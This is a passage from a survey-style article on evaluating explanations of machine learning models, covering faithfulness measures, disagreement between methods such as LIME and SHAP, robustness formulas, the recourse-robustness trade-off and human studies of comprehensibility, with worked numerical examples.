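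Rawal and colleagues then tested AXE on ten models trained on data about credit and crime. Like the models Dylan Slack and others had built to deceive LIME or SHAP, each one discriminated but made a harmless "foil" feature appear responsible. Rawal and colleagues wrote some explanations that correctly named the protected feature and others that named a foil, and a good measure should score the correct ones higher.

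AXE did so for all ten models. PGI, which measures how much the output changes when noise is added to the top features, failed for three. PGU, which adds noise to the unimportant features, failed for seven. Two of PGI's successes were also unconvincing, because the correct explanations scored 0.006 while explanations that named neither the protected feature nor a foil scored more than ten times as much. In a separate comparison on standard benchmark data, PGI and PGU also ranked randomly generated explanations surprisingly high.

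AXE measures how well a feature predicts the model's output, so it can't show whether the model uses that feature. If x₂ is a copy of x₁ and the model uses only x₁, both columns have the same neighbours, so an explanation that names x₂ gets the same score as one that names x₁. An auditor could not use AXE to find out whether a lender's model relied on race or on a neighbourhood code that matched it exactly. AXE also ignores the signs of the explanation's feature scores.

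AXE can be rather coarse for a single prediction. Rawal and colleagues used five neighbours to score four explanations of one diabetes prediction, and got 1.0 for SHAP, 0.8 for Integrated Gradients, 0.6 for LIME and 0.4 for the gradient. They conclude that SHAP's explanation was the most useful, but the gap between SHAP and Integrated Gradients is only one neighbour.

### How often do methods disagree?

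These tests matter partly because different methods often disagree about the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues first asked 25 data scientists what they would count as a disagreement. Most said that explanations disagree when they differ in their top features, the order of those features or their signs. Nearly all said that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements.

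The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on four data sets:

- COMPAS: seven features of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for several defendants.
- German Credit: twenty features of 1,000 loan applicants. Disagreement was sometimes stronger than on COMPAS, possibly because there were more features to put in order.
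- AG News: news text, with words as features. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations.
- ImageNet: photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001.

On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with gradient times input, but agreement between the two pairs was much weaker.

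In a second study, 25 participants, 12 of whom had also been interviewed, saw pairs of explanations chosen because they conflicted. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradient times input in 7.0%. Their most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%), their own intuition about the case (32%) and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and only two suggested measuring something like faithfulness.

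Newer work finds disagreement even when the method stays the same. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from satellite radar images, notes that occlusion scores shift with the settings for deleting parts of an image. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used SHAP to explain pairs of different models that made the same prediction, across 20 data sets. The two explanations differed in at least one of their top three features in 76.8% of cases and shared none of them in 8.0%.

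The second result doesn't count against SHAP, because faithful explanations of two models should differ if the models reach the same prediction in different ways. Agreement between methods isn't evidence of faithfulness either, since the gradient and leave-one-out both give every feature a score of zero for min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1). *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, which may confuse users less but doesn't show that the methods are right.

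Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative only if the methods share a value function, baseline, path and distribution of altered inputs. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then comparing those four choices. By that standard, many of the conflicts in Krishna and colleagues' study are between methods that compute different quantities.

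### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, worked out what those questions are. They showed that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the original model on altered copies of the input. The methods differ in how they alter the input and in what the linear model has to match:

| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model matches |
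|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny random changes to all features | Rate of change |
| SmoothGrad | Larger random changes to all features | Rate of change |
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | Larger random changes to all features | Output |
| Gradient times input | Whole input scaled down very slightly | Rate of change |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Rate of change |
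| Occlusion | One feature set to zero | Output |
| LIME | Random sets of features set to zero, with LIME's weights | Output |
| KernelSHAP | Random sets of features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Output |

This explains the pattern in Krishna and colleagues' results. The gradient is the limit of SmoothGrad as the random changes shrink, and gradient times input is the limit of Integrated Gradients as the scaling factor approaches 1.

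Han and colleagues also proved, in a "no free lunch" theorem, that no explanation is accurate for every set of altered inputs unless the original model is as simple as the explanation. We can see why in the drug model, where the predicted benefit rises from 0 to 2.25 and falls back to 0 between doses of 0 and 3. Any straight line is off by at least 1.125 at some dose, so it is inaccurate in some neighbourhood containing that dose. The theorem does not guarantee that this neighbourhood matters to anyone.

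Users should therefore decide which changes to the input interest them before they choose a method. In the drug example, they would use the gradient to study the effect of a slightly higher dose, and Integrated Gradients or SHAP to compare the current dose with no drug.

Han and colleagues add a second rule, called model recovery, which requires the explanation of a linear model to reproduce that model. For continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. They therefore recommend the first three, or versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input that leave out the multiplication. The multiplication is a rather weak reason to reject a method, since anyone who knows a feature's value can divide by it, unless it is zero. Their objection to LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion is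 more serious, because it applies even to modified versions of these methods. The model sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so a method that only switches x between these values gives x a score of 0 and misses how the model behaves in between.

### Do the tests agree with each other?

Which explanation method does best on a faithfulness test can depend on how the test alters the features. Han and colleagues used each method to explain 100 of a neural network's predictions of life expectancy, then altered the features that the method had ranked lowest. If the ranking is good, this should barely change the prediction. When they set these features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the gradient did best. The results were consistent across their other models and a data set on home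 loans.

Rawal and colleagues point out that for any test of this kind, we can construct an explanation method that gets the best possible result by fitting the test's own altered inputs. Yeh and colleagues had proved much the same thing six years earlier, though they presented it as a way to unify existing methods and design new ones. Both readings are reasonable. A test can legitimately favour a method if the test's alterations are the ones the user cares about, but it then can't neutrally compare methods built for different alterations.

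*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compared measures of faithfulness on tabular classification problems and found that the measures also disagree with one another. A data scientist who uses them to settle a conflict between LIME and SHAP may therefore have to decide which measure to believe.

A good score on a deletion or infidelity test is evidence that the explanation predicts how the model responds to the alterations used in that test. If a lender wants to tell applicants how paying off part of their debt would change the model's output, it should test the explanation by lowering debts by realistic amounts. A good score from blanking out whole columns would not show that the explanation is accurate for partial repayments.

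## How is robustness measured, and what does it cost?

In a faithfulness test, researchers change the input to see whether the scores predict the model's response. In a robustness test, they check whether the scores themselves change when they shouldn't. The word "robustness" covers four demands:

- Similar inputs get similar explanations. Two loan applicants whose incomes differ by a few dollars should not get opposite reasons for a refusal.
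- Repeated runs agree. LIME and sampled SHAP use random numbers, so one applicant can get different scores from the same model on two runs.
- Equally accurate models agree. If a lender retrains its model and the accuracy stays the same, the reasons should too.
- Irrelevant shifts in the data change nothing. For instance, it should not matter whether the lender records income in full or as the amount above 10,000.

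A method can meet some of these requirements and fail others. For example, the plain gradient is the same on every run for a given input, but it can change abruptly between two nearly identical inputs.

### Formulas for nearby inputs

Let φ(x) be the list of scores for input x, and let ‖·‖ be the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the scores by the change in the input and look for the worst case:

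L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all y within a distance ε of x.

This is the local Lipschitz estimate. If the features are categories, small changes make little sense, so they search only among real test examples.

Yeh and colleagues leave out the division. Their max-sensitivity is

SENS(x) = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, over all y within a distance r of x.

The function |x| shows how the two measures differ. Its gradient is −1 at x = −0.01 and 1 at x = 0.01, so it changes by 2 over a distance of 0.02, a ratio of 100. Between −0.001 and 0.001 the ratio is 1,000, and it grows without limit as the points approach zero. Max-sensitivity stays at 2 however close the points are. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity partly because ReLU networks have many such corners, where the gradient jumps.

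Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use percentage changes, so that they can compare methods whose scores have different ranges. Their relative input stability is

RIS(x) = max ‖(φ(x) − φ(y)) / φ(x)‖ / max(‖(x − y) / x‖, c).

The formula divides by φ(x) and x feature by feature. Here, y ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and c is a small number that prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable explanation. For the pair −0.01 and 0.01, the score and the input both change by 200%, so the ratio is 1.

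A network can reach the same prediction for two similar inputs by activating different neurons, and Agarwal and colleagues argue that the explanations should then differ. They therefore also propose two variants. One divides by the percentage change in the network's internal representation, and the other by the change in its raw output. The output of |x| is the same at −0.01 and 0.01, so the second variant gives 2/c, which is very large when c is small.

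The same jump therefore counts as 100, 2, 1 or almost any large number, depending on the formula. Percentages can also mislead, because a score close to zero can change by thousands of percent without making any practical difference. All these formulas use the worst case, which a few isolated points can determine. Subhash and colleagues describe an alternative that averages the change over random nearby inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal and use their estimate only to compare methods.

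### Early findings of instability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the worst nearby input with ε = 0.1. Each search could run the explanation method up to 200 times, or 40 times for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier on a simple two-feature data set, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. In a test on 100 handwritten digits, small changes to the image significantly affected every method, and LIME most of all. For one photograph of a dog, a barely visible change lowered the predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map looked very different.

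They concluded that methods that alter the input, such as LIME, are less stable than gradient methods. Random sampling may account for part of this difference. Two runs of LIME on the same input give slightly different scores, and dividing that difference by the tiny distance between two inputs produces a large ratio. The local Lipschitz estimate can't separate this noise from a real response to the change in input unless both runs use the same random numbers.

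Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods, with randomly assigned scores as a control, on data about credit, bail and income. They made 50 slightly altered copies of each of 100 test points per data set. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best, by 12.7% on average, on the variants of the stability measure that take the model's behaviour into account.

Instability also allows deliberate manipulation. Researchers have shown that someone can greatly change an explanation without changing the model's prediction.

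More recent results also depend on the method and the data. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) applied LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT to the same neural network and found LIME and SHAP much less robust than DeepLIFT on average. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the local Lipschitz estimate to find where SHAP is unstable. On ten tabular data sets, SHAP's scores tended to be less stable in regions where the classes overlap, meaning that similar cases have different outcomes. When they measured this overlap with an ensemble of decision trees, its rank correlation with instability ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 across the ten data sets.

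Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend counterfactuals in such regions, and no explanation at all where the model has seen too few similar cases. Withholding an explanation in those cases is sensible. The evidence for using counterfactuals is weaker, because they measured how close the nearest example of another class was. A nearby counterfactual may be easy to reach but still unstable, since two similar people may well have different nearest examples where the classes are mixed.

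### Do repeated runs agree?

LIME's results vary because it fits its linear model to a fresh random sample each time. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that two runs can even conflict. To measure the agreement, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) runs LIME R times on the same image and averages the rank correlation ρ over all pairs of runs:

Consistency = 2 / (R(R − 1)) × Σ ρ(run a, run b), over all pairs a < b.

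A value of 1 means that every run puts the regions of the image in the same order.

SHAP has the same problem when it estimates Shapley values from samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an applicant whom a model refuses with high confidence. In one SHAP run, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run on the same model and applicant, they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

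Hwang and colleagues tested five types of model on four data sets. They ran SHAP five times for each person, drawing a new sample of 100 background rows each time to fill in the missing features. Measuring the Euclidean distance between the scores from different runs often made the results look more stable than they were. For example, the scores 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08 are only 0.028 away from 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10, but they rank the features in the opposite order. Measures based on the ranking showed substantial changes between runs, even in the top feature and even when the model was confident.

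A better sampling method reduced the differences in the size of the scores but not the changes in ranking. Summarising the background data by cluster centres made the runs agree more, but the scores could then differ sharply from those computed from all the training data, because the clusters are in effect a different baseline. Resampling the background also changes the baseline slightly each time, so not all the disagreement is estimation error. A lender could fix the background and the random seed to get the same answer every time, but the reasons given to the applicant would still depend on an arbitrary choice.

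Other robustness tests are easy to misread without a measurement of this noise. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest on census data to predict income and explained its predictions for 120 people. Patel then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band, using six different sets of bands, and compared the resulting change in the age score with the change from rerunning the method.

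KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than its own noise in all six cases, and the typical change was 2.4 to 59 times the noise. LIME's score did so in only two cases. But LIME's scores were also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run, which could have hidden a real effect, so the lower count doesn't show that LIME is more robust. The order of the features hardly changed for either method. Hwang and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with small changes in the size of the scores and large changes in the order of the features, so a study that reports only size or only order can miss the instability.

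### Equally accurate models and irrelevant shifts

Retraining a model can change its explanations as much as rerunning the explanation method does. Hwang and colleagues varied the random seed for training while keeping SHAP's settings fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning SHAP on the smaller data sets, and less on the larger ones. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* cites earlier evidence that Integrated Gradients also varies between training runs. It proposes a reliability score that measures how much explanations agree across models with equivalent predictions.

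Models that work differently should get different explanations, so it is not always a good sign when explanations agree across models. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared explanations across sets of models that were about equally good. SHAP gave two models different top features in 10% to 12% of comparisons, whereas LIME almost never did. The paper attributes this to LIME's linear approximations, which tend to pick the same dominant feature for every model, while SHAP preserves differences between models.

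Requiring agreement therefore suits a scientist using a model to learn about the world better than it suits an auditor examining one particular model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead uses the same set of concepts and the same baseline in every training run. But this approach applies only to building new models, so it can't help with one that already exists.

A simple irrelevant shift is to add a constant to a feature and adjust the model so that its outputs stay the same. Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues proposed this test in 2017 and found that most saliency methods fail it. In the loan model from the first section, suppose the lender records income as the amount above 10 (thousand) and raises the model's constant from 30 to 36. Every applicant's credit score stays the same, as does the income gradient of 0.6, but the refused applicant's gradient times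 input for income falls from 24 to 18. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero changes in the same way, because zero now means an income of 10. With the average applicant as the baseline, Integrated Gradients still gives income −6.

Real changes in the data are seldom so clearly irrelevant. Patel's age bands changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people, but 45% to 94% of people got a markedly different SHAP score for age while their predicted class stayed the same. Patel also proves that KernelSHAP gives exactly the scores it would give if the person and everyone in the background data really had the rounded ages. With three bands, rounding moved people's ages by 6.4 years on average, so it is reasonable for a faithful explanation to change.

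### A single score for reliability

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, try to combine several of these demands. They state four axioms: an explanation should change little under small changes to the input, agree before and after someone merges redundant features, change smoothly as the model changes, and withstand mild shifts in the data. For each kind of change, they calculate the drift Δ, the average distance between the explanations before and after it. Their Explanation Reliability Index is

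ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ),

which is 1 for an explanation that never changes and approaches 0 as the drift grows. For small input changes, Integrated Gradients had an index of about 0.50 on brain recordings, motion-sensor data and electricity demand, and SHAP had 0.51 to 0.57. On an image data set, Integrated Gradients reached 0.99.

These numbers are hard to interpret. With ordinary distance, the index depends on the units of the scores, so a drift of one credit point gives an index of ½, while the same drift expressed in hundredths of a point gives about 0.01. The results table also lists a negative drift for SHAP, although a distance cannot be negative. On all three data sets, randomly generated scores drifted less over time than those of Integrated Gradients, SHAP or DeepLIFT, so random scores rank as more reliable than the real methods on this component.

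The axiom about redundant features conflicts with the Shapley axioms. Suppose a model uses two identical features equally and together they account for 6 points. By symmetry and efficiency, each scores 3, and a single merged feature would score 6. Sengupta and colleagues drop one of the two scores and compare the remaining 3 with the merged feature's 6, so they count a drift of 3. If they added the two scores instead, they would count no drift.

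### Why stability alone proves little

Yeh and colleagues point out that the explanation with the best possible max-sensitivity is a constant one. If a lender tells every applicant "income −6, debt −5, years in the job +4", the explanation is perfectly robust and useless. Sengupta and colleagues demonstrate this with real numbers. They measured how much each kind of explanation drifts over time, then trained a linear model on the features it ranked highest to see how much of the variation in the outcome those features could predict:

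| Explanation | Drift over time | ERI | Share of variation predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3.87 | 0.21 | 87% |
| Average scores, for every input | 0 | 1 | 23% |
| Constant | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The most useful explanation has by far the lowest index. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient, although their table shows that a rather unreliable explanation can still be useful.

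Sometimes a faithful explanation has to change abruptly because the model does. Suppose a lender's model subtracts 10 points for debt, but only if the applicant's income is below 40. A faithful explanation would give debt a score of −10 for an applicant with an income of 39.9, and 0 for one with the same debt and an income of 40.1. A method that has to give both applicants nearly the same score could choose −5, but that would be wrong by 5 points for each. Subhash and colleagues therefore recommend maximizing robustness subject to a minimum level of faithfulness. They also cite a proof that more robust models have more robust explanations, so the way to make explanations more robust may be to change the model.

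Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discuss an image classifier that responds partly to background noise. An engineer debugging it needs an explanation that includes the noise, even if that makes the scores unstable. Someone who wants to understand the objects in the images would rather see only the features on which the model relies consistently. They argue that for this second purpose, the explanation may even have to be more robust than the model.

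### When averaging helps both

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. With normally distributed noise a of standard deviation σ, the score for a single feature is

φ(x) = E[f′(x + a)].

For |x| with σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad changes the scores at −0.01 and 0.01 from −1 and 1 to −0.08 and 0.08, so the ratio of score change to input change falls from 100 to 8. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves more generally that SmoothGrad's local Lipschitz estimate has an upper bound proportional to the model's largest gradient divided by σ, whatever the number of features.

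Whether this makes the explanation more or less faithful depends on which changes the user cares about. At x = 0.01, the gradient of 1 predicts the effect of a change of 0.005 exactly, while SmoothGrad predicts only 8% of it. But for random changes with a standard deviation of 0.1, the infidelity (the average squared error of the predicted change in output) is about 0.017 for the gradient and 0.0085 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad has the lowest possible infidelity of any score when the changes are normally distributed with the same spread as its noise.

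Yeh and colleagues give general conditions under which smoothing reduces infidelity. It helps when the explanation varies much more than the model does in the neighbourhood, and when the errors at nearby points have different signs and so cancel out. For example, f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x) is never more than 0.01 away from a straight line, but its gradient swings between 0 and 2. Averaging over a neighbourhood much wider than the ripples gives a score very close to 1, which is both more stable and a better guide to any sizeable change. (The printed theorem allows one of its two constants, C₁, to be as high as 1/√2, but its bound makes sense only below ¼.)

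They also measured both properties on three sets of images, with these results before and after smoothing:

| Images and method | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |

In the last two rows, Yeh and colleagues multiplied each score by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Smoothing made neither property worse in any row of the table, but the gradient's max-sensitivity on CIFAR-10 was unchanged to two decimal places. Their claim that smoothing improved both properties for every method and data set is therefore slightly too strong.

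As the noise level σ grows, the SmoothGrad scores for |x| approach zero at every input, so the explanation becomes constant and useless. Unlike the plain gradient, SmoothGrad can also give different scores on repeated runs, because in practice it averages over a limited number of copies of the input with random noise added.

### Recourse and robustness can conflict

An applicant most wants an explanation to show how to get a different decision, and averaging cannot always preserve this information. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no attribution method can always provide such recourse and also be continuous. Continuity is a weak form of robustness that forbids sudden jumps in the scores but does not limit how fast they may change.

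The definition of recourse is lenient. A person can change their input by at most a distance δ. If some input within that distance would give a good enough result, the scores must point towards one such input, but can have any nonzero size. Otherwise, the scores can be anything.

Suppose a lender approves loans of 10 thousand or less, which are low-risk, and loans of 30 thousand or more, which come with collateral, but refuses amounts in between. The model's output is (x − 20)² − 100, where x is the amount requested in thousands, and the lender approves the loan if the output is at least zero. Applicants can change their request by up to 15 thousand. Someone who asks for 12 thousand can get approval only by asking for less, because 30 thousand is too far away. Someone who asks for 28 thousand can get it only by asking for more, and someone who asks for 20 thousand can do either.

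The score must therefore be negative at 12 and positive at 28. If it is continuous, it must pass through zero somewhere in between. The applicant at that point gets a score of zero, which gives no direction, even though every applicant between 12 and 28 has at least one way to get approval. A method that avoids zero has to jump from "ask for less" to "ask for more", so two applicants with almost identical requests get opposite advice.

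Fokkema and colleagues prove that such a model exists for any measure of benefit that depends only on the outputs before and after the change, under a few mild conditions. For example, some people must need to change their input to benefit, and the range of possible inputs must be longer than δ. A simple function like x² is enough. SmoothGrad gives it a score of 2x, so the score at x = 0 is zero even though a person there could raise the output by moving in either direction.

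Integrated Gradients is also continuous in their examples, but it fails in another way. For f(x) = e^(−x²) with a baseline of 0, its score is f(x) − 1, which is negative on both sides of 0. Someone who starts well to the right of 0 and wants a lower output has to move further right, but the negative score seems to point left. As in the drug example, the score measures a difference from the baseline, but users who want recourse may well read it as a direction.

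Fokkema and colleagues also tested several methods on a program that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero, SHAP gave them all tiny negative scores, and one version of LIME gave them all large positive ones. Changing every pixel by the same amount does not affect the contrast, so none of these explanations would have helped someone fix the picture.

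The theorem does not apply when the inputs that lead to approval form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the region. Every refused applicant then has a single nearest point of approval, and the direction to that point changes continuously, so a counterfactual explanation provides both recourse and robustness. The original loan model, which approves anyone with a score of at least 55, meets this condition because it is linear, but the model with two separate approval ranges does not.

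For other models, Fokkema and colleagues give priority to recourse and consider several ways to limit the loss of robustness. One is to accept that the advice changes abruptly at a few inputs. In the example, the nearest approved amount is ambiguous only at exactly 20, but applicants just below and just above 20 get opposite advice. Another is to explain the decision with a more abstract feature. If the feature is the distance from 20, the advice to every refused applicant is to increase it, but they still have to choose a direction.

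The lender could also list all the options instead of choosing one. Applicants who ask for less than 15 would learn that they can ask for less, those who ask for more than 25 that they can ask for more, and those in between that they can do either. The list still changes at 15 and 25, but only by one option, so similar applicants never get opposite advice.

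## What makes an explanation comprehensible, and how is that tested?

Comprehensibility is how well the intended people can understand an explanation and use it for a particular task. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, similarly define interpretability as the ability to explain something "in understandable terms to a human". They expect needs to vary with expertise and time. A doctor at the bedside has to grasp an explanation quickly, while a scientist may spend hours on one. Length can also matter. A lender that lists every route to loan approval gives steadier advice than one that picks a single route, but applicants have more to read. Whether they can use the longer list depends on who they are and what they need it for.

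Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe engineers who deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a clear rationale. But the road-safety manager or clinician who receives the list wants to know how the prediction would change under a feasible intervention, which the list does not show. The refused loan applicant's scores of −6, −5 and +4 do not show this either.

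Comprehensibility is easily confused with plausibility (the explanation looks right), satisfaction (people like it) and trust (people are willing to rely on the model). LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier was easy to understand but looked wrong, so a reader who understood it would rightly have trusted the classifier less. People can also like a neat bar chart that they have misread.

### What people expect from an explanation

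*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Its main conclusion is that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

People usually ask why something happened instead of something else they had expected. Miller calls the expected alternative the foil. Suppose a program labels a picture as a beetle. If someone asks why it isn't a spider, it is enough to say that the animal has six legs instead of eight. Flies also have six legs, so explaining why it isn't a fly takes a different feature, such as the number of eyes, which is two for beetles and five for flies in Miller's simplified table.

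People also expect an explanation to give one or two causes, not all of them, and extra information can do harm. Miller describes an experiment in which Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger told participants that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. When they added irrelevant facts about the student, the predictions became less extreme in both groups. In a follow-up study, the effect disappeared among participants who were told that the facts had been picked at random, which suggests that people assume whatever an explainer mentions is relevant.

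Finally, people fit their explanations to what the listener already knows. In another experiment that Miller reviews, participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. They talked about the circumstances of the fight if they believed the partner already knew about George, and about George if they believed the partner already knew the circumstances.

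A list of feature scores meets these expectations only in part:

- Contrast. The baseline acts as a foil, but often not the one the user has in mind. Scores against the average applicant answer the question "why 51 instead of 58?", while the applicant probably wants to know "why refused instead of approved?" A comparison with a typical successful applicant comes closer.
- Selection. A full list selects nothing. Somebody can cut it to the top few features, but the remaining scores then no longer add up to the gap. The applicant's two largest scores sum to −11, and the gap is −7. (A line for "everything else, +4" would repair this.)
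- Social fit. Every reader gets the same list, whatever they already know.

Miller adds that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities or statistical patterns, and that displaying a chain of causes is not enough to explain something, because a lay user may be unable to interpret it. Most of the experiments concern how people explain human behaviour and everyday events. We can reasonably expect similar habits in people who read SHAP scores, but this inference needs testing.

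### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort such tests by how close they come to real use:

1. Application-grounded evaluation uses real people on real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses. The researchers measure whether the explanation improves the result, for instance by helping doctors to catch errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing it with explanations written by people.
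2. Human-grounded evaluation uses real people on simplified tasks. Lay participants are cheaper and easier to find than doctors, and the researchers can control the conditions.
3. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people, only a formula that stands in for comprehensibility.

Doshi-Velez and Kim think the third level is appropriate mainly when earlier experiments with people have validated the formula. They also ask researchers to claim no more than their level of evaluation supports.

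The usual formulas count things. One is the number of features shown, and another is sparsity, the share of features with a score of zero. A third is the entropy of the scores, which also registers how evenly they are spread. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total, ignoring signs, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally important features that would have the same entropy. For the scores −6, −5 and +4, H is 1.57, equivalent to 2.96 equally important features. When the comparison is with the typical successful applicant, the scores are 0, −10 and −4, and H is 0.86, equivalent to 1.82 features. The second explanation is simpler by all three formulas.

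None of these formulas depends on what the features mean, so an explanation that mentions height, age and weight gets the same result as one that mentions three blood enzymes. Doshi-Velez and Kim also point out that it is not obvious how to use sparsity to compare a short list of features with a short list of typical examples.

### Does a longer explanation take more effort?

Two related experiments tested whether an explanation's size matters to people, and which kind of size. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of 452. Participants saw a few if-then rules describing an alien's tastes in food or its medical treatment, along with some observations and a recommendation, and had to decide whether the recommendation agreed with the rules. The rules were about aliens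 so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 367. It added two tasks, which were to work out a recommendation from the rules and to decide whether changing one observation would affect whether the recommendation was right.

Both teams varied the number of lines, the number of new concepts and how often the same condition appeared. A new concept was a combination of conditions, such as "coughing or checking the news", which the rules either defined under a name ("windy") or spelled out each time. The table gives the estimated change in response time in seconds, with a range because each experiment had a food version and a medical version:

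| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.3 to +3.8 | +1.0 to +1.2 |
| One more new concept | +4.6 to +8.4 | +5.9 to +6.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +2.1 to +2.4 | +0.9 to +1.9 |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −11.8 to −15.3 | −7.9 to −13.0 |

The last row shows that participants were faster with fewer, longer lines than with separate definitions to look up. This surprised both teams, who had expected named concepts to help.

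Lage and colleagues conclude that the type of complexity matters. Over the range they tested, new concepts added about 20 seconds and extra length about 10, while repetition had no statistically significant effect. The earlier experiment supports this ordering less clearly, because going from two lines to ten added 26 to 30 seconds, about as much as going from one new concept to five. So a formula that only counts lines or features probably misses something, but these results don't determine how much weight each kind of complexity should get.

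The effects on accuracy were much weaker. In the medical version of Narayanan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell slightly as the rules got longer and rose slightly as they introduced more concepts, perhaps because harder material made people concentrate. Lage and colleagues found that no variation significantly affected accuracy. Both teams had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty mostly slowed them down.

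The task made more difference to how easily people understood the rules. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, people took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed observation than to work out a recommendation from the same rules, and they generally made more mistakes.

These samples are large for the field, but both teams dropped people who failed the practice questions, which left only 41% of recruits in the later study. The results therefore describe people who could already do the task. The researchers also wrote the rules by hand, and an extra feature score may not take a reader as much time as an extra rule.

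### Four ways to test understanding

Researchers who want to know whether people have understood an explanation mostly use one of these tests:

| Test | What participants do | What success suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predict the model's output for an input | They can anticipate the model on similar inputs | Whether they know what a change would do |
| Counterfactual simulation | Predict the output after a change to an explained input | They can follow the effect of such changes | Changes that the test did not include |
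| Verbal description | Say in their own words what the explanation or model does | They can put the rule into words | Whether they can apply it, or can predict without being able to say how |
| Questionnaire | Rate clarity, satisfaction or trust | They feel that they understand | Whether they do |

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of the counterfactual test, participants say what would have to change to get a different output. A second version, in which participants predict the effect of a given change, is easier to score. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the second version to compare feature scores put into words with the reasons that language models generate for their own answers.

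Forward simulation does not reliably test understanding when the scores satisfy efficiency. Participants who see the average of 58 and the scores −6, −5 and +4 can add them up to get the prediction of 51 without understanding anything about the model. A fair test has to use inputs that the explanations did not cover.

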